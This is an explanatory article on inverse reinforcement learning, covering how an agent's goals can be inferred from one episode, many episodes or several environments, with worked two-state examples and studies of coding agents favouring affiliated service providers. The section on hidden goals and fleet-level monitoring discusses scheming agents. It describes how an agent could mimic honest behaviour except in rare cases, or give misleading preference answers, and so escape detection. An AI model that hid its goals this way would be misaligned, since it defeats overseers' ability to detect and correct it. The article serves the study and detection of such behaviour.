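# Inferring an agent's goals from one episode versus many episodes

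## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Goal inference is the attempt to work out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Economists took up the problem in the 1970s to learn what people value from the choices they make. Machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

Knowing an agent's goal is more useful to an observer than a summary of its past behaviour, because the goal carries over to situations nobody has seen. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of how Danes would buy cars under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists used purchases made under the high tax to estimate what Danish car buyers value, then computed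 what the same buyers would do under other rates.

Suppose a developer asks an AI coding assistant to add email to a web application, and it picks a particular supplier. This one choice shows little more than that the assistant sometimes picks this supplier. It may have looked for the best service for the job or repeated the most common name in its training data, or someone may have built it to steer business to that supplier. If an observer then finds the same supplier in 6,000 of 10,000 comparable tasks, they can estimate the rate to within about one percentage point, but all three explanations remain possible.

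In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no tools. In the 102 answers where they could identify a main choice of email service, the agent picked Resend 64 times and its rival SendGrid 7 times. They say they cannot tell whether such choices reflect a tool's quality or how often it appears in the training data.

Whether 60% is suspicious depends on what an assistant with no stake in the matter would have done, which is hard to establish. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of such choices, rejects equal shares as a baseline because the candidates are rarely equally suitable. Market shares are not much better. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) examined code from seven language models in *The Invisible Hand*, Microsoft's Azure appeared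 in 2% of the code for cloud hosting, although its market share was 23%. A lopsided share can also arise without any interest behind it. In the same study, DeepSeek-V2.5, from a company with no known tie to Google, used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers to speech-recognition tasks.

A better way to test for favouritism is to compare a model with other models on the same tasks. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models whose makers have ties to a provider of online services with three models whose makers have none. Six of the ten chose the affiliated provider significantly more often than the unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. In one messaging task, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which wrote it for Amazon's. A Google model's choice of Google in that task is no evidence of favouritism,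 because the unaffiliated models also chose Google, but the Amazon models' choice is at least some evidence. Even so, a model could choose the affiliated provider more often out of a habit learned from in-house training examples. An agent with a goal, rather than a habit, should change its actions when circumstances change so that it still reaches the same result.

### Terms and notation

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. An *episode* is one run of an agent from start to finish, such as one coding task or one conversation. At each step the agent is in a *state*, takes an *action*, and arrives in a new state. For a coding assistant, the state is the request, the files and everything it has read so far. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions, which for an AI agent is its transcript.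 The *environment* consists of the states, the available actions and the rules for what follows each action. It does not include the reward.

An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *reward function* describes its goal numerically, by specifying how much each state or action is worth to it. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

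In symbols, S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The discount factor is γ, the reward r(s, a), and the policy π(a | s). The agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Notation varies between authors. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) write f for the reward in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor.

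An agent that maximises this sum perfectly will typically take one action in each state, every time, and so would never split 60 to 40 between suppliers in identical circumstances. Real agents do split. The usual model for them is the *soft-optimal* agent (also called entropy-regularised), which chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

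The sum runs over all actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting soft-optimally afterwards, and λ sets how random the agent is. As λ approaches zero, the agent's behaviour approaches that of the perfect maximiser. If an agent splits its choices 60 to 40 between two suppliers, their Q values differ by about 0.41λ. The split therefore measures the strength of a preference only relative to λ, so a steady agent with a mild preference can produce the same split as an erratic agent with a strong one.

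That randomness could also come from an agent that always takes its best action but reacts to circumstances the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, under standard assumptions about those circumstances, both explanations lead to the same formula and that no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

### Whether the goal can be found, and how much data it takes

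The inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem is to find the reward function r, given the environment, the discount factor and a record of behaviour. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell presented three methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two assume complete knowledge of the policy. The third handles what they call the more realistic case, in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

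That division corresponds to two questions about inferring a goal from behaviour. One is *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the goal, apart from differences that never affect behaviour. The other is *sample complexity*, which is how many observations it takes to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence.

Cao and colleagues make the same distinction between two steps. The observer first estimates the policy by calculating the fraction of visits to state s on which the agent took action a. With enough visits, this fraction settles on π(a | s). If the 10,000 email tasks were identical, 6,000 out of 10,000 would be such an estimate for one action in one state. The observer must then infer the reward from the policy, and more counting does not help with this step because many reward functions fit the same policy. A goal can therefore be identifiable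 but need more episodes than anyone will collect, or be unidentifiable even when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

### Three ways of getting more data

An observer can add data in three ways, and each contributes differently to inferring the goal, so "one episode versus many" is not a single scale from little data to a lot.

A longer episode can, in principle, reveal much more about an agent's goals. Cao and colleagues show that one endless trajectory of a soft-optimal agent reveals its whole policy, so long as the agent can get from every state to every other. This works because each time the process returns to a given state, what happens next is an independent draw, a property that *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) also uses. But most tasks do not return to earlier states. A coding assistant chooses an email supplier once,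 and the rest of the episode takes place in a project that already contains that choice. Catal and colleagues had agents write repositories of ten files, some with no technical need to use the same provider as the first. When the first file used the affiliated provider, later unrelated files did too, up to 90.3% of the time for the most persistent model, so ten files from such an agent provide not much more evidence about its goals than one.

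*Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) quantifies the effect of this kind of dependence in a simpler problem, linear regression with n unknowns per output, using m trajectories of T steps each. Once m is at least about as large as n, the worst-case error shrinks like n/(mT), as if all mT data points were independent. With fewer trajectories, it can be as bad as n²/(m²T), which is larger by a factor of n/m. For 100 unknowns and 10 trajectories, that makes the error ten times larger. The bad case is a system whose starting state keeps affecting all its later states. Goal inference is a different problem from regression, but the same lasting dependence arises when an agent builds on its own earlier choices.

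The observer can instead run more episodes in the same environment. Each fresh start gives an independent sample of the agent's behaviour, which is why Ong and Vikati wiped the project clean between prompts. These runs only improve the estimate of the agent's policy in the states they visit.

The observer can also change the environment so that rival goals would lead to different behaviour. If the usual supplier becomes the worst choice for the job, an assistant that wants the best service should drop it, while one that serves the supplier should find a reason to keep it. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmless version of this test on four coding agents. It used six pairs of equally workable ways to write a piece of code, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. In a project without relevant examples, all four agents favoured the same option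 in every pair. The researchers then rewrote the existing code to use the opposite option throughout, and the agents followed it in 359 of 360 runs. The task description did ask them to follow existing conventions, so part of this is obedience. But the result shows that the apparent preference was only a fallback, which more runs in the project without examples could not have shown.

One could technically treat the two projects as two starting states of one larger environment. That choice matters less than whether the change between projects alters which action serves which goal.

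The number of episodes alone doesn't show how much of the data is repetition and how much is variety. Ong and Vikati's 2,430 episodes, for example, come from 270 combinations of prompt and project, each run three times on each of three models.

### When copies of a model count as one agent

Ten thousand copies of an AI model are much closer to being one agent than ten thousand people who choose the same supplier, each for their own reasons. The copies share the same weights, the numbers that training leaves in the network, so with the same input and settings, every copy gives each action the same probability. An observer can then treat their runs as repeated draws from one policy. IRL commonly assumes this. In Kang's set-up, for instance, all the data comes from a single expert policy.

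The condition about input fails most often in practice. For a language model, everything in the input belongs to the state, including instructions that the end user never sees. When Zhu and colleagues set all the existing code against a target option, two agents adopted the target in none of 60 runs. With a written rule favouring the target, they produced working code that used it in 59 of 60. In real open-source projects, a similar rule in an instruction file that the software loads automatically moved the result from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. So the 6,000 recommendations might all come from tasks in which a company's standing instructions named the supplier, while the instructions in the other 4,000 tasks did not. The 60% average would then describe no individual task and give no evidence about the model's own goals.

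Updating a model to a new version or fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) changes its weights and therefore its policy. Suppose one copy in ten runs a modified version that always picks the supplier, while the rest pick it 55.6% of the time. The pooled figure is again 60%, which hides the modified copies, the ones worth worrying about. Users bring different projects, so the overall share can also change when the users change, even if the model stays the same. If copies share files or keep notes from earlier conversations, their runs are no longer independent.

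The remedy is to split the records by instructions, version and type of task before pooling them. In Ong and Vikati's data, the three models had the same favourite in 18 of 20 categories when compared within one programming language. Pooling across languages was more misleading than pooling across models. The models chose the hosting service Vercel in 77% of deployment answers overall, but they chose it every time in the JavaScript projects, and chose a competitor, Railway, 82% of the time in the Python project.

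### Hidden goals and fleet-level monitoring

A *hidden goal* is an objective that an agent pursues but does not disclose and that its developers did not intend. The supplier's secret salesman would have one, unless its developers had built it in. The idea is close to what AI safety researchers call scheming, which *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as agents covertly pursuing misaligned goals.

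A model's *fleet* is all of its running copies, across users and tasks. *Fleet-level monitoring* means looking for evidence in the copies' pooled records as well as in each individual record. Much of the practice comes from ordinary quality control. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) separates checks within a run from checks across runs. A developer guide from OpenAI gives the example of an agent that misses the same signal in run after run, a pattern that teams can see only by looking at all the runs together. The case for pooling is stronger when goals are hidden, because a small bias that looks innocent in any one transcript can stand out across thousands.

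Even many episodes may not reveal an agent's goal. An assistant might recommend a supplier it favours exactly as often as an honest assistant would, except on very large contracts. If the records include no such contracts, the two assistants' transcripts will have the same statistics, and we could not tell them apart even with a million more transcripts of the same kind.

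## What repeated episodes in one environment cannot settle

An observer can miss a goal because the records lack the cases that would reveal it, such as very large contracts. A harder problem is that many reward functions fit the same policy, so even an observer who knows exactly how an agent behaves in every state of one environment cannot, in general, work out its goal.

### Why a constant reward explains every policy

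Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the agent takes one fixed action in each state. Label that action a₁ everywhere. Let P₁ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a₁, and Pₐ the same matrix for some other action a. The value V of following the policy forever satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so

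V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. The immediate reward plays no part in this comparison, because it is the same whichever action the agent takes. A set of lecture slides by Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition in these steps. In full, it requires that for every other action a,

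(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

If the reward is 1 in every state and the discount factor is 0.9, every state is worth 10 whatever the agent does. All actions then lead to equally valuable next states, so the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with the agent being indifferent to everything.

If rewards can depend on actions, Cao and colleagues describe another trivial answer, a reward that is positive for whatever the agent was seen to do and zero for anything else. To choose among possible rewards, Ng and Russell preferred the one that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. They call this a heuristic, and it gives no reason to think that the agent has that reward.

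Soft-optimal agents reveal more about their rewards. With a constant reward, a soft-optimal agent takes every action equally often because it has no reason to prefer any of them. If an agent with two actions takes one of them 80% of the time, its reward is not constant. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the constant-reward example has given people the false impression that no reward can be identified. But many other rewards remain possible after the constant reward is ruled out.

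### What the whole policy leaves open

The value of a state to a soft-optimal agent is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), with the sum over all actions. The formula for its policy then becomes π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, E[V(s′)], taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ E[V(s′)] + V(s).

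An observer who knew V could calculate the reward directly. They know only π, however, and Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that π carries no information about V. The observer can put any function v in its place, and the resulting reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

produces exactly the same policy.

To check this, suppose that v gives the values of the states. Then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)], which simplifies to λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the formula for the value of a state gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s). The probabilities add up to one, so the second term is zero and the result is v(s). Because γ is less than one, only one function can satisfy this equation for a given reward, so v is the value function. The policy is exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ), which is π.

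The ambiguity arises because Q adds an action's immediate reward to the reward the agent expects from it later, and behaviour depends only on the total. A coding assistant that chooses a supplier might value making that choice, or it might dislike the choice itself but want the project to end up depending on the supplier.

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy gives k probabilities in each state, but they must add up to one, so only k − 1 are independent. The observer therefore has n(k − 1) facts about nk unknowns, which leaves n free, one for each value of v. With ten states and five actions, the observer can learn 40 numbers but needs 50. Nine of the ten missing numbers can change the goal. The tenth can't, because adding the same amount to v in every state only adds a constant to every reward.

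The number of episodes does not appear in this calculation. The calculation also assumes that the observer already knows γ, λ and the rules of the environment, which makes the inference easier.

### Two opposite goals with the same behaviour

One example environment has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. The agent leaves A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The table gives its rewards under two choices of v, with the value for A first.

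| Action | Probability | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Leave A | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Stay in B | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Leave B | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 |

The reward for leaving B is −1.61 in the first column, tied for the lowest, and log 0.2 − 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 8.39 in the second, the highest. Both reward functions produce exactly the behaviour described.

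Leaving B has the highest immediate reward, but the agent does it only one time in five because returning to B has a reward of −9.22. If the agent stays, it receives 0.78 and keeps a position worth 10, for a total of 0.78 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.78. If it leaves, it receives 8.39 and arrives in A, which is worth 0. The difference is 1.39, the logarithm of 4, so the agent stays four times as often as it leaves. The first reward function gives the same difference more simply, because −0.22 is also 1.39 more than −1.61.

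The first reward function, though it looks like the natural reading, sets v to zero and so assumes that the agent cares only about immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption.

### Reward shaping

The second reward function takes the first and adds 10 to the reward for every action in B and subtracts 9 from the reward for every action that leads to B. Researchers call this kind of change *reward shaping*. In general, it adds Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)] to the reward, where Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state.

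Shaping has no effect on behaviour because the additions cancel along the way. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₂) − …

and everything after the first term disappears. An agent that starts in B collects 10 more in total whatever it does, and an agent that starts in A collects nothing more. Neither has any reason to act differently.

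When rewards depend only on the state and the action, two rewards give the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for the equivalent model in economics.

Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, because the model took the price of a new engine as given. Kang shows that knowing one reward per state is enough to determine all the others.

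The inferred rewards then depend heavily on which reward the observer claims to know. If staying is worth zero in both states of the example, leaving A must be worth 13.86 and leaving B −13.86. If moving is worth zero instead, staying in B is worth 0.73 and staying in A −0.73. Each assumption gives a unique reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, so no number of episodes in this environment could show that either is wrong. The economist who knows the price of an engine has a reason to choose one assumption, but an observer of an AI agent rarely has anything comparable.

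A purely mathematical rule for picking one reward has the same limitation. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use least squares to select a single reward from all those that fit. They say this step chooses a representative reward but does not remove the ambiguity.

The problem also arises with infinitely many states, where the observer is missing a whole function instead of n numbers. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the same family of rewards fits when the states form a continuum, such as the positions of a robot arm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to very general state and action spaces, for tasks of fixed length whose rewards may change at each step. They find that the observer can determine the reward only up to shaping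 and up to changes in situations that the agent has zero probability of meeting.

### One endless episode and many short ones

So far the observer has known the whole policy. How many episodes they need to learn it depends on whether the episodes end.

In the two-state environment, one endless episode is enough to determine both probabilities, because the agent keeps returning to both states. A thousand more episodes would only confirm the same probabilities.

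A finite episode may not reveal the whole policy. If the agent starts in B and makes ten decisions, there is a 13% chance that it makes all of them in B. The observer then learns nothing about how the agent behaves in A. Even if they knew its exact probabilities in B, they would have only one number to determine four rewards. That leaves three degrees of freedom, compared with two when they know the whole policy.

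If the agent visits only m of the n states, the number of free reward values rises from n to n + (n − m)(k − 1). For ten states and five actions, an episode that visits four states leaves at least 34 of the 50 reward values free. More episodes can fill in the missing parts of the policy and reduce that number to 10, but they cannot reduce it below 10.

Repeated episodes can reveal more about an agent's goal if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, because the mistakes are also evidence. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what remains unknown after unlimited data of various kinds. A soft-optimal agent has some chance of taking any action, even a poor one, so with enough episodes it visits every state it can reach. A perfect optimiser may never enter some states it could reach. Its rewards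 there could be almost anything, as long as they would not have made going there better than what it did.

| Unlimited data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a soft-optimal agent | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Episodes of a soft-optimal agent | The same, plus all rewards in states that it cannot reach |
| The full policy of a perfect optimiser | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
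| Episodes of a perfect optimiser | The same, plus almost all rewards in states that it never visits |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectories | Only the rewards for transitions that cannot happen |

The table includes how reward is divided among outcomes because Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the next state as well. If a piece of code works half the time, an agent that receives a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure will behave exactly like one that receives 1 either way.

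The last row describes a different kind of evidence. Someone who has the goal repeatedly picks the better of two short trajectories, making more mistakes when the two are close in value. Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the rate of mistakes shows how much better one trajectory is than the other. This works well for learning what cooperative people want, but an agent with a hidden goal could give misleading answers.

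The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict or copy the agent in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent's full policy predict the same behaviour there. But those rewards can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguity about the reward, and suggest that data from several environments could reduce it.

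Another reason these results describe the best case is that they assume the observer has the right model of how the agent makes decisions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely fit either the perfect or the soft-optimal model exactly.

### Tasks with a known end

Episodes from one environment do identify the reward in some cases, such as when the task always ends after a fixed number of steps.

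Because an agent may behave differently as the end of an episode approaches, its policy needs a separate set of probabilities for each step. A single episode shows each step only once, so the observer needs many episodes to learn the policy. If the reward can also change from step to step, the ambiguity is as bad as before. Over T steps there are nkT unknown rewards and n(k − 1)T independent probabilities, which leaves nT values free.

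The observer can infer more if the reward stays the same throughout, because there are then only nk unknowns and each extra step can add information about them. The last decision is especially useful because it depends only on the immediate reward and any reward for the final state. If the observer knows the final reward, they can use the last decision to compare the immediate rewards of the actions. They can then infer how much the agent values being in each state from how its earlier decisions differ from the last one.

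The two goals in the two-state example are indistinguishable in an endless task, but they are easy to tell apart if the task ends after two decisions with no final reward. An agent with the first reward function leaves A with probability 0.8 at either decision. An agent with the second leaves A with probability 0.8 at the first decision but only 0.0005 at the last, because moving to B gives a reward of −9.22 and no time remains to collect the 8.39 for leaving B.

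This depends on knowing the final reward. If the second agent also receives 10 for finishing in B, it leaves A with probability 0.8 at both decisions, just like the first agent. An AI agent that cares about what happens after its task ends in effect has a final reward that the observer does not know. For the supplier's secret salesman, the final reward could be the years of fees after the project ends.

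Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions for this method to work. Their Theorem 3 requires that the agent be able to reach every state from its starting point in the same number of steps. Their Theorem 4 adds a condition on the expected discounted time the agent spends in each of the n states. Each sequence of actions gives a list of these n times, and n of the lists must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. When the first condition holds, the policy and the final reward determine the reward function up to a constant if and only if the second also holds.

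When each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, it is enough that the agent can stay where it starts. If it can also reach every state within d moves, d + 1 decisions are enough. In the two-state example, d is 1, so two decisions are enough.

Kim and colleagues had already found a closely related rule for environments where each action has only one possible outcome and the agent can always get back to where it was. With long enough episodes, the reward is identifiable if and only if no whole number greater than one divides the length of every loop. They advise a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values to build a maze where the mouse can stay still, because staying still is a loop of length one, which guarantees that the condition holds.

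Suppose a maze is laid out like a chessboard, and every move takes the mouse from a black square to a white one or back. Adding 1 to every reward on black squares and subtracting 1/γ from every reward on white squares changes the discounted total by the same amount for every route of a given length from the same starting square. The mouse therefore behaves as before, and an experimenter could not detect the change however many times the mouse ran through this maze.

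Randomness in the environment can also make an agent's goal impossible to infer. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. An agent that receives 10 extra reward in one state and an agent that receives the same reward everywhere both act at random there, because their actions have no effect on where they end up. Cao and colleagues show that the method for deterministic tasks also works in random environments if the agent has enough control, which requires at least as many genuinely different actions in each state as there are possible next states.

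### Goals that depend only on the state

The ambiguity can also disappear if the observer assumes the reward depends on the state and not the action. Every action in a given state then gives the same immediate reward, so any preference between actions must come from the states they lead to.

In the endless version of the example, the agent in A is four times as likely to move as to stay. Under this assumption, 0.9 × (v(B) − v(A)) must equal log 4, so B is worth 1.54 more than A in the long run. The agent's behaviour in B gives the same figure. The reward for each step must therefore be 1.54 higher in B than in A. The only other rewards of this type that fit are those that add the same constant to both states.

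The agent's behaviour could have ruled the assumption out. If the agent had left B half the time, its choices there would have implied that A and B were equally valuable, contradicting its choices in A. In Theorem 5, Cao and colleagues generalise this test by writing one equation for each state and action and checking whether any v satisfies them all.

The answer is unique only if the agent's choices also connect the states. Two states are linked if the agent can move to either one from the same state by choosing different actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, the reward is identifiable if and only if a chain of these links joins all the states. The reward in the chessboard maze is again not identifiable, because no square leads to both a black square and a white one.

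Some well-known IRL software relies on this assumption. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's and tries to recover a reward that carries over to new environments. Kang shows that the method can separate the reward from shaping only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and the training reaches its exact solution.

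Passing the test does not prove that the assumption is true. An agent may well have both goals about states, such as "the project uses this supplier", and goals about actions, such as "never lie to the user". If the agent in the example has the second reward function, with its 8.39 for leaving B, its behaviour still passes the test. An observer who assumes a state-only reward will then wrongly conclude that the agent simply likes being in B, even after a million episodes.

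## What episodes in different environments can settle

Watching the same agent in a second environment can settle questions that no number of episodes in the first could. In the two-state example, two very different reward functions produce the same behaviour, but only at one discount factor and under one set of rules about what each action does. If either changes, the agent's behaviour may reveal its goal.

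### Harmless ambiguity and removable ambiguity

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity arises because the same goal can be written as different sets of rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes none of the agent's choices in any environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when different goals lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far.

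Amin and Singh also count the constant reward as a representational ambiguity, though the label is slightly awkward. A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, so no series of experiments can rule it out. Amin and Singh only require that a method find the right goal for every agent that has one.

They study perfect optimisers whose reward depends only on the state, and they describe the effect of further experiments geometrically. With d states, a reward function is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Ng and Russell's condition for a policy to be optimal is a set of linear inequalities, so the rewards that fit an observed policy fill a region with flat sides. Older methods pick one point in that region by some rule of thumb. A second environment produces its own region, and the true reward must lie in both, so the possible rewards shrink to the overlap. More episodes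 in the original environment only reproduce the original region.

In one example, an agent walks through a grid by the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. The observer moves the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. At a discount factor of 0.8, a reward seven steps further away counts for about a fifth as much, so y must be worth at least about a fifth as much as x.

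Amin and Singh also simulated agents on 10-by-10 grids where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried many combinations of layout and selection rule. With only one layout, even the best combination gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square's reward.

An observer with complete control over the rules can test the agent's preferences much more directly. Amin and Singh first find the agent's best and worst states by making it choose between pairs of states. For every other state s, they let it choose between staying in s permanently and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent stops gambling once α passes 0.3, then the value of s is 70% of the way from the worst state's value to the best's. The method needs few environments because a single one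 can include this choice in every state at once, but Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic.

### When two environments are enough

With a soft-optimal agent, the observer can also learn the size of the rewards relative to λ, so only the zero point must remain unknown. Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues gives the conditions under which two environments determine everything else.

In one environment, any choice of v gives a reward that fits. Suppose the same agent also acts in a second environment, with its own transition rules and discount factor, and use subscripts 1 and 2 for the two environments. The reward is the same in both, so for every state and action

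λ log π₁(a | s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a | s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] + v₂(s).

The observer knows everything here except v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, that makes nk equations in 2n unknowns.

The equations always leave the zero point open. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations leave nothing else open. In that case, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant.

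Data from two environments can test the assumption that an agent has a fixed goal and pursues it soft-optimally, because we may find that no reward fits the agent's behavior in both. Data from a single endless environment can never contradict this assumption, since some reward fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

### The two-state example at a lower discount factor

We call the example's reward function with v = (0, 0) the plain reward and the one with v = (0, 10) the shaped reward. The shaped reward gives 8.39 for leaving B and −9.22 for leaving A. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent leaves A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 under either reward.

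In the next case, the discount factor is lowered to 0.5 and everything else stays the same. An observer can't change an agent's discount factor directly, but a 44% chance of the task ending after each step has the same effect if the agent knows about it and cares about nothing after the end.

Under the plain reward, both states have zero value for the agent at any discount factor. The agent still leaves A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

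Under the shaped reward, A now has a value of −3.08 and B has a value of 6.92. If the agent leaves B, it receives 8.39 plus half of −3.08, or 6.85. If it stays, it receives 0.78 plus half of 6.92, or 4.24. The difference of 2.61 makes it leave B with probability 0.93, about 14 times as often as it stays. It leaves A with probability 0.07. The penalty for getting back to B used to keep the agent there, but the agent now discounts future penalties much more heavily.

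An observer who sees these new probabilities can work backwards to the reward. Let d be how much more B is worth than A at the old discount factor, and e the same difference at the new one. Comparing the two states' equations for staying, and then those for leaving, gives

1.39 + 0.1d = −2.61 + 0.5e

−1.39 + 1.9d = 2.61 + 1.5e

and the only solution is d = e = 10, which is the shaped reward. If the agent had kept to 0.8 and 0.2, the equations would have been 0.1d = 0.5e and 1.9d = 1.5e. Their only solution is zero, which is the plain reward.

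The example also shows how much guesswork goes into predicting behaviour in a new environment from behaviour in a single old one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies such predictions. The analysis first requires a normalisation, a rule that selects one reward function from all those that fit. The paper's guarantees apply to the selected reward, whether or not it is the agent's own. The table gives five rewards that all exactly fit the behaviour at 0.9, with the behaviour each predicts at 0.5.

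| Reward | Probability of leaving A | Probability of leaving B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Shaped | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Staying is worth zero | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Moving is worth zero | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Depends only on the state | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Knowing the agent's policy at 0.5 would rule out at least four of the five. The probabilities in each row add up to 1, as they do for every other reward that fits at 0.9. If the agent left both states 60% of the time at 0.5, no fixed reward could explain its behaviour.

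### Testing whether two environments differ enough

It is hard to check by hand whether two larger environments are value-distinguishing. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the definition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the test places I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all k actions into a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its columns are independent. The rank is one less than the number of columns because no observer can determine the constant.

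Environments that differ haphazardly usually pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and every one had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, although they differed only in how often a move went to a random neighbouring square (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other).

The test is simpler if only the discount factor differs. Their Corollary 5 takes the transition matrix of one action, subtracts the matrix of each other action in turn, and stacks the differences. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the result has rank n − 1. In the two-state example, with a semicolon between the rows, staying minus moving is

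(1, 0; 0, 1) − (0, 1; 1, 0) = (1, −1; −1, 1).

The bottom row is the negative of the top row, so the rank is 1, which is n − 1 for two states. Any two different discount factors therefore identify the reward.

Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single environment. The chessboard maze doesn't meet it, so to identify the mouse's reward, the experimenter would have to change the maze itself, not just the discount factor.

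Two environments can also pass the test and still provide very little evidence. If the lower discount factor in the example is 0.89 instead of 0.5, then under the shaped reward the agent would leave A with probability 0.78 and B with probability 0.22. Those are hard to tell from 0.8 and 0.2, and Cao and colleagues warn that in such cases a small error in estimating the policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Errors in estimating the environment's rules can also make a matrix pass when it should fail, and Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that grows in proportion to those errors.

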